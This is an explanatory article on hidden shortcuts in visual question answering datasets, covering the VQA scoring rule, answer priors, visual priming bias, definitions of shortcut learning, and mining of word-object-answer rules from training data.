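# Hidden shortcuts in visual question answering data and the use of controlled synthetic data to detect them

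## Visual question answering, its datasets and its scores

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. The question may require naming an object, counting people, judging a color or explaining why a girl is crying, so a program that answered all such questions well would have solved a good part of computer vision. As an example of a practical use, Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, a review of the field's first datasets and methods, describe a blind person asking about the pictures in a social media feed. Much of the research, though, uses VQA to test whether a machine can reason about what an image shows. The datasets weaken this test because they contain shortcuts, which are patterns that predict correct answers without that reasoning. Researchers have tried to find and remove shortcuts in collections of photographs.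 They have also built artificial images and questions, using a program to control what appears and how often.

A VQA model is a function that takes an image *v* and a question *q* and returns an answer *a*. The training set consists of many triplets of image, question and correct answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the function to match those answers as often as possible. Researchers then measure how often the model is right on triplets they kept out of training.

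*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph with a tennis racket in it and the question "What sport can be played in the background?", also worded in the paper as "What sport field is in the background?" The correct answer is soccer. UpDown and ViLBERT, which both receive the photograph along with the question, answered "tennis". A question-only model, trained on questions and answers without the images, answered "baseball".

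### How the 2015 dataset was made and scored

The racket photograph comes from the second edition of a dataset first released in 2015 as VQA. The first edition used 204,721 photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. For each photograph, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each wrote one question. The instructions described a smart robot that could already recognize objects, places and facial expressions, and asked the workers to stump it with a question that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. The question also had to be unanswerable without the image. Ten other workers then answered each of the 614,163 questions in a brief phrase.

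The answers average only 1.1 words, which makes automatic scoring practical. Image captioning, the task of describing a picture in a sentence, is harder to score automatically because many different captions suit the same picture. Kafle and Kanan cite a comparison in which a standard automatic measure ranked machine captions above human ones, while only 23.3% of human judges rated the machine captions as equal or better.

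For VQA the makers settled on a rule that tolerates some disagreement among people. If *n* of the ten workers gave the same answer as the model, the model's accuracy on that question is

accuracy = min(*n*/3, 1).

An answer gets full marks if it matches those of at least three workers. Software first puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits and strips punctuation and articles, and the match must then be exact. If seven workers had written "soccer" for the racket photograph, two "football" and one "tennis", the answer "soccer" would score 1, "football" 0.67 and "tennis" 0.33. "Soccer field" would score 0, though few people would call it wrong. In practice the makers leave out each of the ten workers in turn, score the model against the remaining nine, and average the ten results, so that a model is scored in the same way as a person whose answer is compared with those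 of nine others. This lowers the scores slightly, so that two matching workers earn 0.6 and three earn 0.9. A model's accuracy on the whole dataset is its mean score over all questions.

People score only 83.3% by this rule, since they word answers differently and sometimes disagree about the facts. Kafle and Kanan found that on more than 59% of the "why" questions, no three workers gave the same answer, so no model can earn full marks on them. The rule is too generous on yes/no questions. If eight workers say "yes" and two say "no", the minority answer still earns 0.67, and on more than 13% of yes/no questions both answers earn full marks. A program that always outputs "yes" therefore scores 71% on the yes/no questions, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them.

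The dataset also has a multiple-choice form with 18 options per question. The options are the correct answer, three answers that workers gave without seeing the image, the ten most common answers in the dataset, and randomly drawn correct answers to other questions, which fill the remaining places.

### Two generations of models

From 2015 to about 2019, most models treated VQA as classification. A convolutional neural network, already trained to label photographs, turned the image into a list of numbers, typically two to four thousand. A second component did the same for the question. The simplest version recorded which words occurred but not their order. A common alternative was an LSTM, a network that processes the words one after another. The model then combined the two lists, for instance by joining them end to end or multiplying them number by number, and passed the result to a classifier.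 The classifier assigned a probability to each answer in a fixed list of common answers, and the model output the most probable one.

The 1,000 most frequent answers cover about 83% of all answers in the 2015 dataset, but a model that chooses from a fixed list of these answers can never produce any other answer.

Most of the work in those years went into the image features and the combining step. Attention mechanisms gave more weight to image regions that seemed relevant to the question. UpDown replaced the grid of regions with a set of detected objects, and ViLBERT added pretraining on a large collection of captioned images. Dancette and colleagues measured an accuracy of 63.5% for UpDown and 67.8% for ViLBERT on the validation questions of the second edition.

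The training signal did not change. Training still raised the probability of the correct answer in each triplet, regardless of which features the model used to reach it. If "what sport" and a racket were enough to make "tennis" probable, training put little pressure on the model to learn to locate the background of a photograph and identify the field in it.

Today's vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Most are built around a large language model, a network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word. According to *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), current designs have converged on three parts: a vision encoder, an adapter and the language model.

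In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) added vision to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that could not process images. They froze the language model and a vision encoder with about 400 million parameters, and trained only a projector of 50 million parameters between them. The encoder divides an image into patches and outputs a list of numbers for each patch. The projector converts each list into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and generates an answer word by word. It does not need a fixed list of answers, and it can write out intermediate reasoning first.

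Freezing the language model is the older method. Most developers now update it together with the encoder, as Lee and colleagues note. Some go further and build "native" multimodal models, which *NaViL* (2025) defines as those that optimize vision and language jointly from end to end. *NeoMME* (2026) lists several, including Fuyu, that feed image patches straight into the main network without a separate encoder. The phrase "a language model that also accepts images" therefore describes most of these systems, but not all. Much of the ability still comes from the language model, and *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) cites evidence that improving it is still the most effective way to improve the combined system.

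This matters for the study of shortcuts. First-generation models learned most of their associations between questions and answers from the VQA training set, where researchers could count them. Current models also learn associations from text that no VQA researcher selected. For example, a current model could have learned from text alone that rackets go with tennis.

### What an accuracy figure cannot show

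Two models could answer questions about the racket photograph and others like it in different ways. One recognizes the field in the background and names the sport. The other outputs "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. In the validation data that Dancette and colleagues used, 291 questions fit this description, and "tennis" is correct for all but three of them. The whole validation set has 214,354 questions, so those three errors lower the second model's score by little more than a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too small to notice in a published score.

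A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. UpDown and ViLBERT may have answered "tennis" because of the racket rule, but a model that failed to process the word "background", or that could not recognize a soccer field, might make the same error. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) criticized the datasets of the time because a low score could reflect poor recognition, poor reasoning or missing common sense, with no way to tell which.

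The problem persists in larger models. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with accompanying images, the GLM-5.2 system of Lee and colleagues scores 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, while random guessing would yield 12.2%. One cannot tell from the standard score how well the system does without the images.

Johnson and colleagues compared the situation to that of Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for apparently doing arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping a foot and was usually right. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that investigators tested the horse with numbers printed on cards. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of the 42 tests where the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of the 49 tests where nobody present did. In another test, the owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear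 and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the tests knowing the answers.

Tests with large blinders then narrowed down the source of the help. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners unintentionally jerked their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they did.

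The investigators had nearly missed this in an earlier attempt with smaller blinders. In 39 of those 108 tests they could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of these correctly. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, could conclude that the horse needed no visual help. A control that blocks most of a cue may still leave enough of it to produce a good score.

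Unlike the horse, which took its cue from a person standing beside it during the test, a VQA model relies on regularities that it learned in training and that also hold in the test data. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a model may correctly answer "snow" to the question "What covers the ground?" because people tend to ask this about snowy pictures. With both the horse and the model, the experimenter can test for a suspected cue by removing or reversing it, leaving the task unchanged, and checking whether the answers are still correct. Johnson and colleagues named their dataset CLEVR, for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning, and pronounce it "clever" in honor of the horse.

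Such experiments are difficult with realistic data, meaning photographs or videos of real scenes, usually with questions that people wrote. Photographers rarely put a racket in front of a soccer field, so a researcher would struggle to find a thousand such pictures. With controlled synthetic data, a program produces the images, the questions or both, and its settings determine what appears and how often. A program could place the racket in front of a soccer field as often as in front of a tennis court, which would make the racket useless for predicting the answer. The control matters more here than the artificial look. The 2015 VQA dataset also included 50,000 cartoon scenes, but people wrote the questions about them freely, so the wording of a question could still give away its likely answer. CLEVR controls both the images, which show simple three-dimensional shapes, and the questions. But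 CLEVR's world is much smaller than the real one, and Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-written program with built-in knowledge of CLEVR's world might score well and be useless on real scenes. They recommended using CLEVR only in combination with other VQA datasets.

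## When a correlation counts as a shortcut

A shortcut must predict correct answers and also bypass the reasoning that the task should test. Counting can establish only the first. In the training set that Dancette and colleagues used, the racket rule gives the correct answer, "tennis", for 98% of the questions it fits. That count can't establish whether a model that follows the rule has skipped the intended reasoning, because this depends on what the question was meant to test.

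The word "shortcut" can refer to a pattern in the data or to a model's reliance on that pattern. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call the pattern a "shortcut opportunity" and use the term shortcut learning when a model's decision rule relies on it. A dataset may contain many shortcut opportunities that a given model does not use.

The term "spurious correlation" comes from statistics, where it means a correlation that arises by chance or from a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Bright nights do not cause high tides, but a model could predict one from the other fairly well. Machine learning researchers seldom use the term in this causal sense. Bell and Wang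 found it used this way in only 12 of the 287 papers they surveyed.

### Priors and visual evidence

An answer prior is how often each answer is correct given only the question or its opening words. For questions that begin "What sport is" in the 2015 dataset, the prior of "tennis" is 0.41, according to Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. Someone who must answer such a question about a badly blurred photograph has good reason to lean toward tennis. Bayes' rule gives the exact balance between the prior and the image:

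P(answer | image, question) ∝ P(image | answer, question) × P(answer | question).

The last factor is the prior. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of this image if that answer is correct. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, one computes the product for every possible answer and scales the products so that they sum to 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that soccer has a prior of 0.05, and that a sharp photograph is 100 times likelier if the answer is soccer than if it is tennis. The odds after looking are

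soccer : tennis = (100 × 0.05) : (1 × 0.41) = 5 : 0.41 ≈ 12 : 1.

Before the photograph is seen, tennis has a probability of 0.41 and soccer 0.05, so tennis is about eight times as probable. A sharp photograph that is 100 times as likely under soccer as under tennis makes soccer about twelve times as probable as tennis. If the photograph fits every other sport as badly as it fits tennis, the probability of soccer is 5/(5 + 0.95), or 84%. If the photograph is blurred until it is only twice as likely under soccer, the products of prior and relative likelihood are 0.10 for soccer and 0.41 for tennis, so tennis is about four times as probable. The two sports are equally probable at a likelihood ratio of 8.2. A model that still answers "tennis" to the sharp photograph makes an error, even though its prior was correct.

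The racket rule fits into the same calculation. If all we know is that the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, the odds of tennis in this training set are about 50 to 1. The mistake is to treat the racket as the only evidence in the image when the picture also shows a soccer field.

Recent experiments suggest that vision-language models trade off priors against evidence in roughly this way, though with the wrong weights. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) uses the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, in which a model's baseline preference between two answers is added to the evidence from a text and from an image. The models' preferences shifted with the reliability of either source. In an experiment from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) that set a verbal cue against a visual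 one, all six models gave the image more weight when an ideal observer would have done so. But their average weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. A second experiment used pictures with colors that contradict prior knowledge. In five of the six models, the prior had more influence as the color became harder to see, as it should under Bayes' rule. It is harder to justify the models' failures on clean images, where they named the color shown only 64 to 79% of the time.

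Much larger failures occur when people edit a very familiar object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to a logo like Adidas's three-striped one and made similar changes to animals, chess pieces and game boards. Leading models of the time counted correctly 17% of the time on average. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so an inability to count can't explain all the errors. Some came from surroundings that made the familiar answer more probable.

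### Neighboring problems

Some of what a model learns from questions alone is useful. In arguing for its method, *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) separates "good" language context, such as learning that "what color" calls for a color, from "bad" language bias, such as tying bananas to yellow. A question's wording can also narrow the choice to sensible answers even when it doesn't determine the correct one. In *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models* (2018), a question-only model answered about 43% of the questions in the second VQA edition correctly, but on a random sample of 200 questions, 88% of its answers were at least plausible.

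A dataset is imbalanced when some answers are much more common than others, which is a different problem from containing shortcuts. Goyal and colleagues explain why making every answer equally frequent overall would leave shortcuts in place. In the 2015 data, "yes" is correct for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock", and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". A dataset could contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and keep both patterns. A question-only model relies on the distribution of answers given the question, P(answer | question), not on P(answer). *Change is Hard* (2023) makes a similar distinction for classifiers in general: class imbalance makes a model too confident in common labels, whereas a spurious correlation makes it too confident in one label whenever a certain attribute is present.

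Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, point out that many imbalances reflect the world, where most roses are red, rather than a defect in data collection. They also define rarity by context. Blue is a rare answer for a rose and red is a rare answer for a violet, so a list of answers that are rare across the whole dataset would miss both.

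Test-set contamination, in which a model's training data includes the test questions and their answers, also produces high scores. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a separate source of false accuracy. A memorized answer helps only with the leaked question, while a shortcut also works on new questions from the same source. Testing on new questions collected in the same way would therefore expose contamination but not a shortcut.

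Researchers use "hallucination" mainly for a model's claims about visual content that is not in the input image, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes. Asadi and colleagues reserve "mirage" for a more extreme case, in which a model describes an image that nobody supplied. A shortcut can cause either, as when a model states that the field behind the racket is a tennis court. But a model can also hallucinate because the picture is too small to make out, and it can follow a shortcut to a correct answer without hallucinating. A low hallucination rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is free of shortcuts.

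### World knowledge and redundant images

World knowledge is harder to separate from shortcuts because most questions require some of it. Naming the sport played on a field, for example, requires knowing what the lines and goals mean. Knowledge becomes a shortcut when it replaces the image. Anyone who knows the usual size of kitchen appliances can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" fairly safely.

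Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, count this as a shortcut. They define an exploitable non-visual shortcut as any pattern, "regardless of origin", that makes the image redundant in a task designed to measure visual understanding. They divide these shortcuts by where a model gets them. A knowledge-based shortcut comes from what a language model learned in pretraining, as with the refrigerator. A statistical shortcut comes from regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes, "2" is the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions. A model could learn this from a few hundred examples from the same source, but not from general knowledge.

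The two kinds call for different remedies. A designer can spread the counts more evenly, but cannot make a language model unlearn the typical height of a refrigerator. The designer would have to film unusual refrigerators instead, or drop the question. Brown and colleagues, who also devised a test for such patterns, let the designer decide whether to remove the bias or accept it. A rule can also have both origins, since a refrigerator's typical height is common knowledge and may recur in the benchmark's answers.

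By this definition, the answers "white" for snow and "blue" for the sky are shortcuts to the extent that a model can give them without the picture. The racket rule is not a shortcut, because a model has to detect the racket. Brown and colleagues deliberately leave out visual shortcuts, and a definition that covers them needs a criterion other than whether a model can answer without the image.

### Failure under changed conditions

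Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails under other conditions. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used at least three rules to separate them, based on the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures with the same arrangement could not show which rule it used. When the researchers put the objects in other positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position.

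"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" classifies decision rules by the data on which they succeed. Some rules fit only the training data, while others also succeed on test data drawn from the same distribution. A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule still works. Ordinary VQA scores come from test data drawn from the training distribution, so they can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

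Answering "white" to questions about the color of snow is a clear case of a shortcut. Dancette and colleagues found that "white" was correct for 91% of the 95 training questions containing "what", "color", "is" and "snow", and for 96% of the 92 such questions in the validation set. The rule passes the ordinary test, but it fails on a question about the color of a snow suit, which is pink, and it would fail on any set of pictures chosen to show dirty snow. Similarly, answering "blue" for the color of the sky fails at sunset, and giving the typical height of a refrigerator fails for a small one under a counter.

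But someone has to choose the changed conditions. As Bell and Wang point out, no rule works on every conceivable distribution, so requiring complete generality would make every correlation spurious. Researchers often ask for robustness to "natural" changes without saying which ones they mean. Using photographs from another city and using photographs from another continent are both natural changes, but a rule that works after the first may fail after the second.

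*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes the two sets of conditions explicit. It splits the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the correct output that the core feature lacks. During deployment, it carries no such information. This definition is precise and suits problems where the core feature leaves some doubt about the correct output. It does not cover the stars and moons, because shape alone distinguishes them and position adds no information once the shape is known, even in training. A network can still prefer a redundant feature because it is easier to learn.

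### Informative words and invariant answers

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and the correct label is spurious. In their main example, the word "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They therefore define a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any one feature. With two labels, P(positive | "amazing") should be 0.5.

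Real data easily depart from this. In Gardner and colleagues' model of biased collection, a person discards each negative example containing the word with probability *r*, so the share of positive examples among those that remain with the word is 1/(2 − *r*). Discarding half of the negative examples raises the share from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, but makes it easier to detect. If, for example, a word goes with one of two labels 51% of the time, the deviation from 50% is well within chance in 1,000 examples but more than six standard errors in 100,000. When they ran such a test on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it flagged even "for" and "to".

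The view is hard to apply to VQA. A question that starts with "How many" is far more likely to have a number than a color as its answer, and no sensible way of collecting questions could prevent that. One could restrict the requirement to answers of the right type, so that the word "snow" would not help a model choose among colors. Even then, the requirement might miss the racket rule, which combines words with an object, because each could be uninformative alone. Gardner and colleagues concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

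The strongest objection is that a correlation between a feature and a label doesn't show whether changing the feature would change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with an artificial language of short restaurant reviews. Suppose that 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" is then informative because it helps predict the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, so the label is invariant to the word.

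Conversely, a word can affect the label without predicting it by itself. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb, as in "isn't disappointing" and "isn't great". Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, so the data pass Gardner's test, but changing either one reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that cleaning up data is most useful for features that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change it. Finding those features takes knowledge of the subject, because one can't tell from the counts alone how changing a feature would affect the label.

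*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns the second question into a requirement that a model's prediction stay the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes. The racket is probably such a part. If an editor replaced it with a suitcase, the sport in the background would still be soccer, so a model whose answer changed would be relying on an irrelevant object.

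The snow and sky examples fit less neatly because the correct answer does depend on the word. Changing "What color is the snow?" to "What color is the car?" may well change the answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from features on which the label depends, and argues that the latter are more common in language tasks. A model needs the word "snow" to find the right part of the image, but should not choose the color from the word alone. Training the model to ignore the word would make it worse. In the refrigerator example, it is more useful to edit the picture. If the refrigerator is made shorter and the model's answer stays the same, the model is not sensitive enough to the image.

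### Rules that are always right

The definitions differ most on rules that have no exceptions in the data. Dancette and colleagues report one such rule, in which the answer is always "wii" when the question contains "what", "they" and "playing" and the image contains a controller. They call it a shortcut because other game consoles have controllers too. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that rules with 100% confidence could be considered correct. Their evaluation does not depend on which view is right, because it uses only questions where a rule fails.

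Under the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, the controller rule is a shortcut if a relevant test includes another console. If no such test exists, nothing distinguishes the rule from the intended solution. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach a similar position mathematically in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, where they note that the field still has no unified formal definition. For tasks with two labels, they call a feature "core" if any two inputs share its value exactly when they share a label, and they prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to another feature. Whether a feature is core therefore depends on which inputs are included. A feature that matches the label perfectly in one dataset is core if only that dataset is considered, but may no longer be core once a single new photograph is added.

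Taken literally, Gardner and colleagues' criterion makes a perfect rule the worst artifact, because its label distribution is as far from uniform as possible. But they make an exception in the task of deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. There, "of" after "have" almost always goes with the noun, and they do not consider this an artifact because English hardly permits anything else. The exception is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of English rather than the statistic.

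How often an object appears with an answer does not determine whether removing the object would change the answer. If every racket in a dataset lies beside a tennis court, the racket always predicts "tennis", but removing it would leave the court in the picture and the answer unchanged. A researcher can discover this only by editing a picture or from prior knowledge of tennis.

Brown and colleagues consider a perfect rule based on the question alone to be the clearest shortcut. Goyal and colleagues suspected that COCO might contain no image for which the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes". If so, "no" is a reasonable answer, but it provides no evidence about a model's vision.

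### The intended task and the conditions of use

These disagreements are partly about purpose. In Bell and Wang's survey, 44% of the papers objected to correlations that fail to generalize, 36% to correlations irrelevant to the task, 28% to harmful ones and 18% to ones a person would not use, with some papers giving several reasons. A correlation can be acceptable on one of these grounds but not another. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about the word "amazing", which is useful for sorting film reviews but misleading for testing whether a machine understands language.

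Whether a correlation counts as a shortcut depends as much on the conditions of use as on the task. Bell and Wang discuss a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. The model had learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, in a position that differed between hospitals. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, the token helped predict it. The token could remain useful for prediction at the same hospitals as long as their patients and practices stayed the same, but a doctor at a new hospital could not rely on it.

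A refrigerator's usual height is a sensible answer for someone roughly estimating how much space a kitchen needs, but a poor one for someone asking whether the refrigerator in a photograph will fit under a particular shelf. In a benchmark of visual measurement, a model that gives the usual height can get credit without measuring the refrigerator in the image.

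## Correlations found in realistic question-answering data

The easiest correlations to find are between a question's opening words and its answer, because researchers only have to group questions by their opening words and count the answers. Goyal and colleagues found that in the 2015 VQA data, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39% of those beginning "How many". A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", ignoring the image and the rest of the question, is right 87% of the time.

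In *VQA*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) found that about 38% of the questions have a yes/no answer. The answer "2" makes up only 26% of the answers to number questions, but it can be correct for 39% of the "How many" questions because the scoring rule gives full marks to an answer that about a third of the workers gave.

A program that always outputs "yes" scores 29.7% on the whole dataset, and one that outputs the most common answer for each type of question scores 37.5%. A question-only network that processes every word scores 50.4%. The paper's best model, which also receives the image, scores 57.8%.

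Common sense explains only part of the network's question-only score. People who answered the questions without the image scored 40.8%, almost ten points below the network. Wording may account for some of the difference, since the network learned from the training set how workers phrase their answers. But wording hardly matters for yes/no questions, and the network's lead was just as large there, 78.4% to 67.6%. The network had evidently learned patterns in this dataset that go beyond general knowledge.

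### Visual priming and other causes

Many of these regularities arose because the workers saw the image before writing a question, and people tend to ask about what they see. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming bias and credit the observation to *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015). In their example, people ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only about pictures that contain a clock tower.

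This effect can be strong. Suppose that 1% of ten million photographs contain a clock, and that workers ask "Is there a clock?" for one in 20 of the photographs with a clock but only one in 100,000 of those without. They would write 5,000 questions with the answer "yes" and 99 with the answer "no". The answer would be "yes" for 98% of the questions, as in the real data, although 99% of the photographs have no clock.

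The 2015 results show the same pattern for all questions that begin "Is there". A question-only model scored 86.5% on them and a model that also received the image scored 86.4%, so the image did not improve accuracy. People scored 72.5% without the image and 96.4% with it.

The workers' instructions could not have prevented this pattern. Workers were told to write questions that require the image, and a question about a clock tower qualifies because nobody can tell from the words alone whether the tower is there. The pattern is visible only across many questions, and each worker saw only a few.

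Priming can also favor "no". Zhang and colleagues studied the 2015 dataset's yes/no questions about cartoon scenes, which people had written in the same way. The answer "yes" scores 97% on the 61 questions that begin "is there a fire", but "no" scores 98% on the 22 that begin "are there leaves on". Workers asked about leaves when a tree had none, and seldom asked about the many trees in full leaf. A program that gave the most common answer for a question's first four words scored 75.1% on the yes/no questions, compared with 68.7% for always answering "yes".

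A limited supply of images has a similar effect. The clip-art library for the cartoon scenes contains no open doors and no rain, so "no" is always the correct answer to "is the door open?" and "is it raining?", and a better-worded request to the workers would not have changed that.

Dataset makers can also introduce correlations when they alter questions or images. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a vision-language model can recognize that a question has no answer. The makers of MM-UPD produced unanswerable questions by removing answer options or inserting standard phrases. In one part of this benchmark, a simple classifier given only the text separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly. In part of another benchmark, TUBench, masking had left traces in the images, and a classifier given only the images did equally well. Neither classifier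 had to compare the question with the image, which the benchmarks are meant to test.

Uneven answer frequencies persist in recent benchmarks. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three current models kept part of their scores when tested without the images. Many of the remaining scores came from a model always giving the same answer, which happened to be common in the task.

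### How early models used the question and the image

A prior in the data affects results only if models rely on it. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested three models trained on the 2015 data. A model without attention answered 54% of the validation questions correctly, one with attention answered 57%, and MCB, which had won that year's VQA competition, answered 60%.

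The researchers first tested the models on shortened questions. Given only the first half of the words, the model without attention gave the same answer as for the full question in 40% of cases, the attention model in 49%, and MCB in 45%. Accuracy on the half-questions was roughly 37 to 42%, or between 67% and 74% of each model's normal accuracy. The first half of "What color are the safety cones?" is "What color are", which shows that the answer is a color but not which object to examine. On yes/no questions, the attention model reached its full accuracy with only the first few words.

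The researchers next kept the question the same and varied the image. They took the 263 questions that occurred with at least 25 different images, such as "How many zebras?", and measured how often each model repeated an answer. The model without attention gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions, compared with 42% for the attention model and 40% for MCB.

This alone does not prove that the models neglected the image. If half of the zebra photographs show two zebras, a perfect model would also answer "2" half of the time. But each model was more accurate on questions where it gave the same answer for just over half of the images than on the validation set as a whole. The difference was large for MCB, at 73% against 60%.

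In the third analysis, the researchers tested whether the models failed on examples unlike those in training. For each validation example, they found the most similar training examples, judged by the model's internal representation of the question and image together, and measured how far the correct answer was in meaning from the answers to those training examples. Accuracy fell as this distance grew, with a correlation of −0.62 for the first two models and −0.47 for MCB. In one case, the question was about the color of some safety cones, which were green. The closest training examples all had orange cones, and the model answered incorrectly, although it had seen both cones and the color green in training.

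Unfamiliar examples may also be harder for other reasons, so shortcuts may not fully explain the correlation. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that the behavior is "correct" in the sense that the models were trained to reproduce the statistics of the dataset and did so.

### Mining rules from one model's answers

Counting opening words cannot uncover the racket rule, because the rule depends on an object in the image as well as words in the question. This kind of correlation is a multimodal shortcut. There are far too many combinations of words and objects for a person to check, but database researchers had already developed algorithms for the similar problem of finding which items often occur together in a large set of records.

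*Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models* applied one of these algorithms to the answers of a single attention model. Each record contained the words of a question, the model's answer, and a "visual word" for the part of the image the model weighted most. The researchers created the visual words by cutting 300,000 patches from COCO photographs and sorting them into 1,250 groups by similarity. Some groups correspond to objects, such as zebras, and others to scenes, such as people eating.

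The algorithm returned human-readable rules. The model tended to answer "4" when asked how many burners a stove has, and "100" when asked how many stripes a zebra has. It answered "movement" when the question contained "why" and "blurry", a rule that involved no visual word. For questions about what a man is doing, the rules led to surfing, skateboarding, snowboarding and playing Wii. For a woman, the search found only stereotyped answers such as "texting", even when the researchers required fewer examples per rule. They suspect that this reflects a skew in the COCO photographs.

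These rules describe one model, and they depend on its attention map correctly showing which part of the image mattered. Rules about color are also hard to find this way, because the network that compared the patches had learned to treat differently colored versions of an object as alike.

### Mining rules from the training data

Dancette and colleagues searched the training data for rules, so the rules they list do not depend on any particular VQA model. They used the second version of the dataset, whose makers had already added images to weaken the answer priors.

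They first turned each training example into a row of ones and zeros. About 13,000 positions record which words occur in the question, another 1,600 record which objects an automatic detector found in the photograph, and 3,000 record the answer. The row for a typical racket example would have ones for "what", "sport", the detected racket, the answer "tennis", and the other words and objects present. The rows don't record word order or where the objects are.

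An algorithm called GMiner then listed every combination of entries that occurs together often enough, which here meant in about eight or more training examples. Each combination that includes an answer becomes a rule. The words and objects form the condition *X*, and the answer *a* is the prediction. Two numbers describe the rule:

support = number of examples that satisfy *X*,

confidence = (number of examples that satisfy *X* and have answer *a*) / support.

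The rule "what + sport + racket → tennis" has a support of 667 and a confidence of 98.05%, so "tennis" is the correct answer for 654 of the 667 training examples that match it.

Three filters reduce the list:

- Rules with a confidence below 30% go.
- If several rules have the same condition but different answers, only the one with the highest confidence stays.
- If a rule adds words or objects to the condition of another rule with the same answer, and its confidence is lower, the longer rule goes. For example, "is + there + cat → yes" at 60% adds nothing to "is + there → yes" at 70%.

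The racket rule passes all three. Its confidence is far above 30%, and no other answer can have a confidence above 2% under the same condition, since only 13 examples remain. A shorter rule, "what + sport → tennis", could replace it only if it were more reliable, but it cannot be, because "baseball" is slightly more common than "tennis" in the second edition's "what sport" questions. This also explains why the question-only model, which had no image in which to detect a racket, answered "baseball" to the question about the soccer field.

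The search produced about 1.12 million rules. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and about a million, or 90%, use both. The total is larger than the number of training examples because many rules overlap. For example, a rule that requires "animals", "what" and a giraffe covers all the examples of a second rule that also requires the word "these".

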